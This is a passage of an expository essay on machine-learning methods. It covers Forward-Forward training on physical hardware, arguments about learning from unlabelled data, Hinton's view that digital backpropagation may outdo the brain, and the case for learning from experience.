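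The early results were also hard to reproduce. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, a poster from a Cambridge machine-learning course, Scholz, Das and Yang reached 96.8% accuracy on MNIST, with more than twice as many errors as Hinton reported. They did not have his code or exact settings, and they found the method very sensitive to the settings and the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent never settled on a solution, while Adam, a common variant that adapts the step size for each weight, worked much better.

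One weakness of the Forward-Forward design is that a lower layer gets no signal about whether its features are useful to the layers above it. Backpropagation provides that signal, as in the first section's example, where the hidden unit's figure of 6 showed how much that unit mattered to the output. Hinton's remedy was a recurrent version that receives the same image over and over, so that a higher layer's activity at one moment can influence a lower layer at the next. This restores some communication from the top but requires many more passes.

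### Tests on physical hardware

Four months later, Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2023), a team led from EPFL in Lausanne, tested the hardware argument in *Backpropagation-free Training of Deep Physical Neural Networks*. They used sound waves in a two-metre box, microwaves in a metal cavity and laser light in an optical fibre as parts of neural networks. The acoustic network learned to recognise spoken vowels. Training it on an imperfect digital simulation of the box gave about 60% accuracy, because what the network learned from the simulation didn't hold for the real box. Forward-Forward, with both passes going through the physical system, reached 94% on unseen examples, close to the accuracy of idealised backpropagation with an exact model. A two-layer optical version classified 97.2% of unseen MNIST digits correctly.

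These experiments also exposed a gap in the claim that Forward-Forward needs no knowledge of its hardware. The weight change in the worked example depended on the slope of the unit's response, which was 1 because the unit was rectified and switched on. If a physical unit's response curve is unknown, so is its slope. Momeni and colleagues acknowledge this in their supplement. They avoided the problem by leaving the physical system untrained and placing an ordinary, trainable set of weights after each pass through it, so that the part they adjusted had no unknown curve in it. Without such an arrangement, training a layer with Forward-Forward requires knowing that layer's response curve, though not those of the other layers.

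Renaudineau and colleagues came closer to the kind of chip Hinton had in mind. They trained a small classifier on arrays of up to 8,064 memristors to distinguish four species of bear. Its inputs were 32 features per photograph, extracted by a vision network already trained on ordinary computers. Each weight was the difference between the conductances of two memristors. The learning rule determined only whether a weight should go up or down, and a single weak pulse to one of the pair then moved it by an uncertain amount. A supervised form of Forward-Forward scored 89.5% and backpropagation on the same devices scored 90.0%, a difference within the variation across five runs. The trained chips kept their accuracy for at least a month.

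Writing weights with these gentle pulses took 460 times less energy than program-and-verify. The researchers used the same pulses for backpropagation, so the saving isn't specific to Forward-Forward. Forward-Forward does save the circuitry for a backward pass, but the experiment didn't measure that directly, because software did the sums for the two-layer networks from the measured conductances.

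A local rule may also have an advantage on noisy devices, where imprecise writes leave errors in the weights. Under backpropagation, errors in later layers distort the signals that train earlier ones. In simulations based on measured memristors, Dupuis and colleagues, from the same group, found that a later local rule reached 84.9% accuracy on photographs of house numbers, compared with 31.5% for their version of backpropagation. They also note that the original Forward-Forward does poorly on deep networks.

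### Whether the model has to be exact

The best reply to Hinton's engineering case is that backpropagation needs a good model of the hardware, but not a perfect one. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021), published the year before his talk, introduced physics-aware training. The physical device runs the forward pass, and a computer runs the backward pass through an approximate digital model of the device. The gradients are slightly wrong, but a step in roughly the right direction still reduces the loss. In the two-weight example, the exact gradients were 12 and 2, and one step cut the loss from 2 to about 0.80. If a faulty model had given gradients of 10 and 3, the step would still have cut the loss to about 0.95.

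Physics-aware training has worked on optical, mechanical and electronic systems, so Hinton overstated the requirement when he spoke of a perfect model, though the paper's wording, about having to learn a model of the black box, leaves room for an imperfect one. But the method needs a digital computer running beside the analog device for as long as it learns, which gives up much of the energy saving. It also depends on the model staying roughly accurate. When Momeni and colleagues simulated a disturbance to a six-layer optical network, physics-aware training with the old model stuck at around 55% accuracy even when the disturbance was small, while their version of Forward-Forward recovered within a few passes. An engineer in a laboratory could take fresh measurements and fit a new model after each disturbance, but this is hard to imagine for a two-dollar toaster.

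So there is a niche for a rule like Forward-Forward in cheap devices that vary, drift and have to keep learning without a computer, but it is still mostly unfilled. Many of the same researchers wrote in a review, *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024), that physical networks remained small laboratory demonstrations and that no way of training them had matched the scale and performance of backpropagation. Guo, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning*, found that most such networks still relied on digital computing for training. By May 2023, Hinton had conceded in the abstract of his Cambridge lecture that backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware".

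## The case that learning from unlabelled data is the main bottleneck

Hinton's other complaint in 2017 was the need for so many labels, which the main form of Forward-Forward does not reduce. He has long argued that a brain or a network must learn most of what it knows from unlabelled data. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, later adopted this view and has become its strongest advocate, describing such learning as the route to the next revolution in AI. Their case rests largely on comparing the number of weights a learner has to set with the amount of information in its training signal.

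### Synapses and seconds

Hinton gave the shortest version of this argument in a Reddit question-and-answer session in November 2014, which KDnuggets covered in *Geoff Hinton AMA*. The brain has about a hundred trillion (10¹⁴) synapses, and a person lives for about a billion (10⁹) seconds. (That is only 32 years, but the argument works with round numbers.) A brain that set all its synapses from experience would therefore have to set 100,000 of them every second.

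The reasoning resembles the rule in algebra that it takes a hundred equations to solve for a hundred unknowns. If the data don't constrain a weight, the learner has no reason to prefer one value to another. Hinton could see only one source of 100,000 constraints a second, which was sensory input, including proprioception (the sense of where one's own limbs are). He concluded that the brain must do a lot of unsupervised learning.

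Labels could not supply nearly enough information to set the brain's synapses. A parent who named one of a thousand objects every second, day and night, would provide only about 10 bits per second. Even if each synapse needed just one bit, that would be too little by a factor of 10,000.

In *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, an undated talk abstract, Hinton applied the same reasoning to machines. He estimated that people recognise objects with about a trillion synapses and that computers would probably need a similar number of weights to compete. He thought this made it necessary to learn useful features from unlabelled examples first. He described two networks, each with about 100 million weights, that matched the best results of the time with far fewer than a million labels each. One of them learned from a collection of 80 million tiny photographs taken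 from the web.

### Bits per label

*Deep Learning for AI*, the three laureates' 2021 Turing lecture, starts instead with the information in a label. A label for one of N categories provides at most log₂(N) bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one of N equally likely categories. For the ten digits of MNIST, the limit is only 3.3 bits, and the average is lower if some categories are more common than others. The lecture makes the same point about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards, since a reward also conveys only a few bits. Sound, images and video carry far more information about the structure of the world.

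In 2012 a network from Hinton's group in Toronto won the annual ImageNet image-recognition contest, almost halving the error rate, and computer-vision researchers quickly abandoned their older methods. The network had about 60 million weights and learned from about 1.28 million photographs, each labelled with one of a thousand classes. At 10 bits each, the labels came to about 13 million bits, or roughly one bit for every five weights. An uncompressed colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 1.2 million bits, 120,000 times as much as its label. So nearly all the information that went into the network was in the pictures, and it was used only to get the labels right.

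### LeCun's change of mind

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, made this case at the AAAI conference in New York in 2020 and credited Hinton with arguing it for decades. "I was skeptical for a long time but changed my mind," he said, according to Synced's *A Turning Point for Deep Learning?* (2020). Hinton, speaking at the same event, said that training his earlier capsule networks with labels had been "bad faith", because he had always known that unsupervised learning was right. In 2017, by contrast, he had told Ng that he might have pushed unsupervised learning too hard.

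TechTalks' *Self-supervised learning* summarises LeCun's comparison of how much a system has to predict in each kind of learning. In reinforcement learning the system gets a single number as reward or punishment, and in supervised learning it predicts a category or a number for each input. In self-supervised learning it might have to predict a whole image. LeCun inferred that a self-supervised system could learn the same amount about the world from fewer samples. If artificial intelligence is a cake, he said, "self-supervised learning is the bulk of the cake".

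### Background knowledge and general intelligence

Learning from unlabelled data is linked to general intelligence because it can provide background knowledge. Within a few months, babies learn about gravity and that objects still exist when out of sight, before anyone sets them a task. LeCun proposed that machines should also learn to represent the world first, so that they could then learn a new task from few examples or trials. He hoped that "some sort of common sense may emerge" from learning by observation. *Deep Learning for AI* gives the example of driving, which people learn in a few hours of practice because they already know so much about the world. It also treats how people learn so much from observation alone as a key question for the future of AI.

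The three laureates also listed ways in which AI fell short of people in 2021:

- Supervised learning needed too many labels, and reinforcement learning needed far too many trials.
- Systems coped badly when conditions differed from those of their training, while people adapt after a few examples.
- Deep learning did best at perception and quick intuitive judgements, and its use for deliberate, step-by-step reasoning was in its infancy.

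Background knowledge could plausibly reduce both the need for examples and the trouble with new conditions. A system that already knows how objects behave has less to learn about each new task, and less to relearn when the lighting changes. The connection with reasoning is looser, because the bit-counting argument doesn't explain why a network that predicts its input should learn to work through a problem. Weak reasoning is also the most dated item on the list, since language models now solve long problems in mathematics and programming step by step. Their developers pre-train them on unlabelled text, which supports the laureates' argument, but then train them further with rewards, so it is hard to tell how much each stage contributes.

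### How much a person takes in

Hinton's count works only if the senses supply at least 100,000 bits a second. Their raw data rate is well above that, according to estimates collected in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). Recordings from a guinea pig's retina, scaled up to the million output cells of a human retina, suggest about 10 million bits a second for one eye. A table from the 1980s also gives 10 million for vision, along with 1 million for touch and 100,000 each for hearing and smell.

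Very little of this seems to reach behaviour. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated that people's actions convey about 10 bits of information a second in almost every case. A typist at 120 words a minute makes 10 keystrokes a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second. A champion who memorises a scrambled Rubik's cube in 5.5 seconds identifies one of about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. According to *Vision* (2025), researchers observed in the 1950s that people recognise only about 40 bits of the megabyte or so that the retina sends to the brain each second.

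| Flow of information | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Cone cells of one eye, capacity (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 billion |
| Optic nerve, upper limit (Zheng and Meister) | 100 million |
| One retina, scaled up from a guinea pig's (Xie and Alanwar) | 10 million |
| Needed to set every synapse, at one bit each (Hinton's count) | 100,000 |
| Reading English (Zheng and Meister) | 28 to 45 |
| Typing English (Zheng and Meister) | 10 |
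| One ImageNet label every second | 10 |

Hinton's premise fails if people also learn at 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who absorbed information at about this rate for 100 years without sleeping would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. They estimate that the synapses can store about 50 terabytes, so more than 99.9% of that capacity would never be needed. Observation would then give a person no more information than the tireless parent did, though still more than real parents do, since they name things much less often.

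But the figure measures learning only indirectly. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), it measures how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can eliminate each second. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument about conscious tasks and memories "pretty airtight". The unconscious signals include the proprioception that Hinton counted, but Sauerbrei's objection is only a partial answer because a signal that corrects a stumble need not leave any lasting change in the synapses.

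Zheng and Meister did consider unconscious learning, and they give a good example. In a classic experiment, kittens raised among vertical stripes saw edge orientations spanning only about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself. Even a kitten that learned the new range perfectly acquired only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. Other general statistics of natural scenes, such as their mix of colours, also take only a few bits to describe. These statistics are much the same all over the visual field, which lets the genome repeat the same types of cell across it.

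This calculation assumes an animal that already has a visual system and only needs to adjust it. An artificial network starts with random weights and has to learn from data whatever its designers have not built in, so it may need far more bits than the kitten. The kitten also learned only about edges in general, and nobody has worked out how many bits it takes to learn what faces look like or what happens to a dropped glass. Nor does anyone know how many bits a second actually change a brain's synapses. Hinton's figure of 100,000 lies between the rate at which information reaches the eye and the much lower rate at which it comes out as behaviour, and the evidence doesn't settle whether the brain learns that fast.

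LeCun's use of raw counts is easier to fault, because his figures have changed. In March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he put the capacity of the optic nerve at about 20 megabytes a second, or about 10¹⁵ bytes over a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours. That was fifty times the text used to train a large language model, which would take 170,000 years to read. By 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he put both the child's visual input and all the text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes. The newer figure for the child agrees better with the guinea-pig estimate, which is about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes for two eyes. But it means the child has seen about as much data as a language model, rather than fifty times as much.

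People born blind are a harder problem for the byte count. On the 1980s figures, they receive about a tenth of the sensory bits that sighted people do, yet nobody thinks they have only a tenth of the knowledge. Xie and Alanwar review evidence that blind and sighted people largely agree about animals' shape, texture and size, and differ most on colour. Blind people learned much of this through language. Hinton's version of the argument still holds because touch alone, at a million bits a second, would provide more than he required.

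LeCun also answers the complaint that video is repetitive by claiming that redundancy is exactly what self-supervised learning needs, as Le (2025) notes in *Model Distillation*. A screen of random static has the most bits, but a model can learn nothing from it because no part helps to predict any other part. English text, by contrast, is redundant. If its 26 letters and the space were chosen at random with equal probability, each character would carry 4.75 bits, but in real English each carries about one. The difference of nearly 4 bits comes from spelling, grammar and meaning, which a model has to learn in order to predict the next character. Redundancy therefore makes video useful to learn from, but it also makes the number of bytes a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

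### More weights than data

The rule from algebra also doesn't apply well to neural networks. The 2012 ImageNet winner had five weights for every bit in its labels, so on a strict reading of the argument the labels could not have determined its weights. It still won after training on those labels, with the help of dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them.

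Hinton took the test much further with the MNIST network he described to Hanson in 2022, which had half a billion weights. The 60,000 MNIST labels contain about 200,000 bits, or one bit for every 2,500 weights. On Zheng and Meister's estimate of 10 bits a second, a brain that learned for 10⁹ seconds would have one bit for every 10,000 synapses. The network was nearly as short of information, and it still learned to read digits.

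In the same conversation, published by AIhub, Hinton granted that big neural networks work surprisingly well without obeying the statisticians' rule that a model should have fewer parameters than there are bits in the data. A network can have enough weights to memorise labels assigned at random, yet when trained on the real labels it finds the structure in the data and generalises well. Hinton called this "very weird". He supposed that fitting the data through real regularities is easier than fitting it through accidents of the sample, but said it would be nice to understand this properly.

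He partly anticipated this problem in 2014, when he suggested in the same Reddit answers that the noisy firing of neurons might help the brain cope with having thousands of times more parameters than experiences. He said this was one of the ideas behind dropout. If noise can do that, the brain doesn't need a constraint for every synapse, so the number of synapses no longer proves that it must get 100,000 constraints a second from its senses.

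By 2022 Hinton was drawing another conclusion from the same ratio. He told Hanson that having so many parameters and so little data "argues against backprop" as the brain's method. This also assumes that some other rule learns more than backpropagation from scarce data when there are plenty of weights, and his MNIST test didn't compare backpropagation with any other rule.

Spare weights do little harm, but no number of them will enable a network to learn that dropped glasses break from 1.6 megabytes of category labels, because the labels don't contain that information. This is a better form of the argument than the one about synapses because it depends on what the learner needs to know, not on how much it can store.

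### Better targets for the same learning rule

Pre-training on unlabelled data can reduce the number of labels a network needs to learn a new task. Suppose pre-training has given a network a thousand useful features. An engineer can then teach it a new yes-or-no task by training only the thousand weights that combine those features, which may take a few hundred or a few thousand labels. Training 60 million weights from scratch on the same labels would probably work badly. Much of what the network learned in pre-training may be irrelevant to the task, but *Deep Learning for AI* treats this waste as acceptable when computing is cheap and labels are expensive.

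Text provides many training targets, but each contains little information. LeCun counts two bytes for each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model predicts, so a token carries at most 16 bits, not much more than an ImageNet label. But he estimates that there are about 10¹³ tokens of training text, or up to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, over ten million times as many as in all the ImageNet labels. Images and video contain far more bits per example but are harder to turn into good targets.

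Video is hard to predict because many different frames could come next. A language model can give every token in its vocabulary a probability, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, and a pixel on the left will be 1 if the ball goes there and 0 if not. A network trained to minimize squared error will predict 0.5 for that pixel, because the expected error is then 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a guess of 0 or 1. The same is true on the right, so the network predicts a half-bright ball in both places. LeCun called this the main technical problem in applying self-supervised learning to video. His proposed solution, JEPA, is to predict an abstract summary of the scene instead of its pixels, so that the network can ignore unpredictable details.

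These methods for learning without labels change the objective and the source of the target but leave the learning rule alone. LeCun told the 2020 conference that most of what people called the limits of deep learning were really limits of supervised learning. *Deep Learning for AI* lists gradient-based learning among the strengths to preserve. Hinton said at the same conference that gradient descent in huge systems was all the field had discovered so far, and that it really worked.

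LeCun's criticism has since shifted from labels to the choice of unlabelled data. Language models learn from unlabelled text, as he recommended, but in a lecture in April 2026 he still called the idea that they will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). He wants systems to learn from video and other sensory data to build world models, which predict what will happen next if they take a given action. His evidence is that no machine handles the physical world as well as a ten-year-old or a house cat, and his argument depends on the claim that text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching. His company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to test this approach. He says its video models can already detect when something impossible happens.

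## The case that backpropagation is enough and may beat the brain

LeCun would change what networks predict and which data they learn from, but he would still train them by backpropagation. Hinton went further in early 2023, concluding that backpropagation on digital computers might already be a better way to acquire knowledge than whatever the brain does. The conclusion overturned an assumption he had held for fifty years, and he reached it while thinking about the analog hardware for which he had designed Forward-Forward.

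### The change of mind

Hinton described the moment on a panel at MIT that October, according to a transcript from the university's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023). In the spring he had been thinking about how to make computing use less energy when he suddenly realised that digital networks trained by backpropagation might be "actually better than what we've got". He said they were somewhat smaller than a brain but held far more knowledge in far fewer weights, and engineers could make many copies that behaved identically. He now thought they were probably a better form of intelligence, but one that needed too much energy to evolve, so people had to build it.

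The remark about evolution is a guess that would be hard to test. It explains why no animal learns by backpropagation even if the method is better, but animals would also not use the method if it were worse.

For fifty years Hinton had believed that making a network a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better. He told the panel that he no longer really believed this, and called it a "radically new thought" for him. According to Analytics India Magazine, he said the same in a lecture at University College Dublin, and added that people might still not understand the brain by the time machines are smarter than them.

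Other researchers still expect to learn something from the brain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) suggests that the brain's variety of cells and complex networks could show how to improve AI. Manolis Kellis, a computational biologist in the audience at MIT, asked Hinton whether the dozens of types of neuron were just a by-product of evolution. Hinton guessed that the variety helps, but that a brain could do pretty well with far fewer types. Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student and OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, thought there might be one, two or three more big ideas to borrow from the brain. He said the difficulty is telling them apart from the enormous number of facts about the brain that don't matter.

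### Knowledge per connection

One of Hinton's two reasons is that large language models appear to store far more knowledge per connection than the brain does. The largest models have about a trillion (10¹²) weights, and a brain has about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses. Yet he estimated on the MIT panel that GPT-4 held about 10,000 times as much knowledge as a person. By these figures, each weight holds about a million times as much knowledge as a synapse.

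In a 2022 interview for AIhub, Hinton told Hanson that the brain's ability to learn a lot from each experience offset this efficiency. By 2023 he saw the efficiency as a sign that the machines were better overall.

He also suggested why having few weights might help. In Sana's podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, he said that a network short of weights has to look for structure that different facts share, because storing the shared structure once takes less room. In his example, GPT-4 was asked why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that the scales of energy and time are very different, but that a hotter heap makes heat faster, just as a bomb that has produced more neutrons produces further neutrons faster. Both are chain reactions. Hinton thought the model had compressed the two into one idea, and that it must have done the same for hundreds of analogies nobody has noticed.

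One good answer is weak evidence for that. Sutskever warned the MIT panel that when a chatbot solves a hard problem, it is difficult to know whether it reasoned or its very large training set contained something similar. Someone may well have already published a comparison of compost to a bomb.

The bigger problem is that the model and the person have had very different amounts of experience. Hinton gave figures for both to Yascha Mounk, in *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, an interview recorded after his 2024 Nobel Prize:

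| | Largest language models | A person |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | about 1 trillion | about 100 trillion |
| Experience | trillions of training examples | about 2 billion seconds of life |
| Connections for each experience | one or fewer | about 50,000 |

LeCun estimates that the training text would take 170,000 years to read, or about 2,000 lifetimes of 80 years. If the model knows 10,000 times as much as a person after reading 2,000 times as much as anyone could in a lifetime, it learns only about five times as much per word. Hinton has more recently said that chatbots know "thousands of times" more than any one person, which could mean they have no advantage per word. These comparisons are rough, because people also learn by seeing and touching, and nobody has a good way to measure how much anyone knows. But the factor of a million comes mostly from dividing by the number of connections,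 which the brain has no need to use sparingly. On Zheng and Meister's estimate, a lifetime of learning would fill less than a thousandth of the brain's storage.

Hinton conceded much of this to Mounk. He said backpropagation is very good when there is lots of experience and few connections, whereas brains have many connections and little experience, so the two are "solving somewhat different problems". Knowledge per connection shows that backpropagation compresses very well, but not that it gets more out of each example than the brain's learning rule does.

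He gave the MIT panel a different argument about how many examples learners need. People used to compare an MIT undergraduate with a network that started from nothing, and the undergraduate needed far less data. The difference is much smaller when the undergraduate and a large language model learn the same new task, because the model also has a rich prior, meaning expectations formed by earlier learning. This is a fair point about learners that already have a prior, but it doesn't tell us which learning rule builds one more efficiently, since the model's prior came from those 2,000 lifetimes of text. Also, a model that picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt does so without changing any weights, so it isn't using backpropagation to learn that task.

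### Copies that pool what they learn

Hinton's other reason is that identical copies of a network can study different data and then combine the results. Suppose two computers each hold a copy of the two-weight network from the first section, with weights of 0.5 and 3. One copy receives an input of 2 with a target of 1, and its gradients are 12 and 2, as before. The other receives an input of 1 with a target of 0.5, and its gradients are 3 and 0.5. The computers exchange their gradients and average them, which gives 7.5 and 1.25. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights in both copies then become 0.425 and 2.9875.

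In both copies, the loss falls from 2 to about 1.18 on the first example and from 0.5 to about 0.30 on the second, although each copy saw only one of them. The copies remain identical, so they can repeat the process with new examples. Mortal computers could not do this, since their weights don't transfer.

On *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the history of the field, Hinton told Tom Mitchell that copies of a model with a trillion weights can share on the order of a trillion bits each time they exchange gradients. He estimated that people share about 100 bits in a sentence, at perhaps ten bits a second at best. At those rates, one gradient exchange carries as much information as ten billion sentences, which would take a speaker over 3,000 years to say.

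The trillion is an upper limit that real training probably doesn't reach. A copy calculates its gradient from the text it has just read, so the gradient can't give the other copies more information than that text contained. Suppose each copy reads a million tokens between exchanges. At LeCun's ceiling of 16 bits a token, the text holds at most 16 million bits, or 160,000 sentences' worth. With 10,000 copies, each could receive up to 1.6 billion sentences' worth at every exchange. The real amount would be lower, because real text carries well under 16 bits a token and much of what one copy reads repeats what another has read. So Hinton's "billions of times better" is possible but generous, and the "millions of times" in the abstract of his June 2025 lecture, on the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, is a safer figure. Writing partly makes up for people's slower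 sharing, since a million people can read the same book, though each of them still has to read it.

Pooling saves time, but it doesn't increase how much the model learns from each example. A single computer that processed both examples in one batch would have arrived at exactly the same two weights. Hinton pointed out to Mitchell that saving time matters most for AI agents that act in the real world. A computer can process stored text or pictures quickly, but an agent that has to wait for other agents to reply can't speed up its own experience, so the only way to gather more in the same time is to run many copies at once.

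This advantage also has little to do with backpropagation. Copies can pool what they learn whenever the hardware runs the same weights in the same way everywhere and the learning rule produces a list of weight changes. Forward-Forward also produces such a list, so copies trained with it on digital computers could average their changes just as easily. Backpropagation on an analog device that behaves differently from others, as in physics-aware training, would lose the advantage. In his 2023 abstract for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Hinton listed the two points separately, writing that digital machines can share what they learn by averaging and can "also" use backpropagation, which scales better. Only the point about scaling is a reason to prefer backpropagation to another learning rule.

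### What Hinton has said since

Hinton still held the 2023 view in 2026, but his emphasis had shifted. He told Mitchell that AI is a better form of intelligence than ours "because it can share". In the Bristol abstract, he listed two huge advantages of digital systems: they can survive the destruction of their hardware, and copies can pool what they learn. Both come from digital hardware, and he did not list better learning from each example.

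In January 2026 he gave a lecture at Queen's University in Canada, announced in the university's *Living with Alien Beings* (2026). According to an unofficial summary, Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he again argued that digital computation is superior. He asked the audience to imagine a thousand students who each take one course and share their weights as they go, so that every student ends up knowing the content of all thousand courses.

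A month later, on the astronomer Neil deGrasse Tyson's programme StarTalk, he recalled how nervous he had become at the start of 2023, when it struck him that digital intelligence might simply be superior to the analog kind in people's heads (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He also said he had failed to work out how the brain learns. People know how a digital computer can find out whether to strengthen or weaken a connection, but not how a brain does.

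Hinton told Mounk he believes that, at a very abstract level, the brain learns much as a language model does. It probably has something like a gradient, meaning some way of telling whether each connection should get stronger or weaker. He thought it possible that the brain gets its gradients by a method other than backpropagation, one that lets it learn faster. But he saw more promise for AI in finding ways around the shortage of data than in copying the brain's method. So he no longer expects, as he did in 2017, that progress will probably need an entirely new method, though he still suspects that the brain uses a different one.

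### More scale, same rule

Hinton told Mounk that he took a long time to accept that gradient descent keeps working as networks grow, a view that doesn't depend on any comparison with the brain. After 1986 he and his colleagues thought they had solved learning. Networks trained by backpropagation became fairly good at reading ZIP codes, and at one point they read the amounts on about 10% of the cheques in North America, but they could not recognise real objects in photographs. He said it would have been embarrassing at the time to insist that a thousand times as much data and computing power might help, because it sounded like an excuse. The networks turned out to need a million times as much of both, and then they worked very well.

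Sutskever saw this sooner. As a student he kept telling Hinton that a bigger network would work better. Hinton told Sana that he had thought this "a bit of a copout" and believed they would need new ideas. He now says Sutskever was basically right, and that although inventions like the transformer helped a lot, the scale of the data and the computation really mattered. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the MIT panel that he had come to a similar conclusion four or five years earlier, when language models seemed to keep improving regularly with size. He compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution, which happened to be lying in the ground. Without the internet, he suggested, researchers might have had to give machines bodies or simulated worlds to learn from.

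Hassabis was describing a resource that could run short, and even believers in scale accept that it might. Hinton told Mounk that larger networks still work better but that the computing power and data they need create practical problems, which he expected new designs and better engineering to ease. Google DeepMind was still getting results from scale in 2026. It credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

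Hinton also argues that a network can be more accurate than the data it learns from. In the Sana interview, he describes an old experiment in which he gave half of the MNIST training digits a wrong label. He never corrected these labels, so the network never saw a mislabeled image with the right answer. After training by backpropagation, its error rate was 5% or less. This is plausible if the wrong labels are random. Half of the sevens are still labeled 7, while each of the nine wrong digits is assigned to only about 5.6% of them, so the correct label is easily the most common one for images of that shape. The network would not recover so well from consistent errors. If most of the sevens were labeled 1, it would learn to classify sevens as ones.

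### Mathematics as a test

At the end of the MIT panel, the chair, Tomaso Poggio, asked whether language models would be able to state a new and non-trivial mathematical conjecture within five years. Sutskever asked whether Poggio was sure they couldn't already. Hassabis was more doubtful. He distinguished between averaging what one has seen, going beyond it (as when the program AlphaGo found a Go move that experts first took for a mistake), and inventing something like Go itself. He said systems could do the first two but still lacked something needed for invention, though he expected machines to manage it eventually. Hinton said he had stopped believing claims about what neural networks would never do, which had once included proving theorems.

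Three years later, networks trained by backpropagation were proving theorems that mathematicians could not:

- In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit.
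- In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).
- The same month Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted a standard assumption about how long it takes to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Computer scientists had supposed that the work must grow roughly as the square of the list's length, and the new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, which the two authors simplified and strengthened.

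These results are strong evidence against the idea that backpropagation had reached its limits in 2017. They are weaker evidence that it beats the brain's learning rule, because the models had far more mathematics to learn from than any mathematician could read. They also don't show what scale alone can do, since developers train such models with rewards too and let them work in large teams. People posed the problems, so the results don't show whether a model could do what Hassabis meant by invention.

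Mathematics may also be an unusually favourable case. Hinton described it to Mounk as a kind of closed world, like chess, in which a system can make a conjecture, try to prove it and learn from the outcome. It can therefore produce its own training data, whereas a biologist has to wait for an experiment to finish.

### Perona's objection

Pietro Perona, who works on computer vision at Caltech, made the best case on the panel that prediction from stored data is not enough. He said that correlations are fine for predicting what will happen, but an agent trying to change the world has to know what causes what, which it can learn only by intervening. For example, the number of umbrellas on a street predicts rain well, but opening an umbrella does not cause rain. A system that only watches the street cannot directly test which one causes the other. Perona's students had built systems that recognise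 about 100,000 species of plants and animals, better than any naturalist. But he said no machine came close to even a "lousy biologist" at planning an experiment and interpreting the results.

That was in 2023, and the gap has narrowed since. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Those tasks were in AI research, where the experiments run on computers. But that November, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. These weaknesses involve some of the skills Perona had in mind.

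Perona objects to the source of the training signal. He wants machines to get it from their own experiments instead of from records of what people did. Even if he is right, a network could still use backpropagation to learn from the results of those experiments.

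## The case that learning from action and reward is what is missing

Perona wanted machines to learn from their own experiments, and David Silver and Richard Sutton base a wider diagnosis of AI's problems on a similar idea. Silver worked on Google DeepMind's Go-playing programs, and Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding reinforcement learning, or learning from rewards. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) wrote that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a good enough foundation. In their view, the problem is that models learn from records of what people have said and done, and then stop learning. They think a system should act, see what happens and keep adjusting for as long as it runs.

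### Why imitation might run out

Silver and Sutton gave two reasons for expecting imitation to reach a limit. The first is that in mathematics, coding and science, developers have already used most of the data that could improve a strong system, or soon will, though Silver and Sutton offered no figures for this. The second is that no record contains a theorem that nobody has proved, so a system can't get it by copying records, however much text is left.

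They also imagined training a system on the reasoning of experts from different periods. A system trained on experts from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on experts from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved from one way of thinking to the next by experimenting, which a pure imitator cannot do. An imitator would learn any mistake that all the experts shared, just as a network would learn consistent errors in the labels of Hinton's digits.

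Silver and Sutton's best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs in a formal language so another program can check every step. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. Silver and Sutton credited this practice with making it the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

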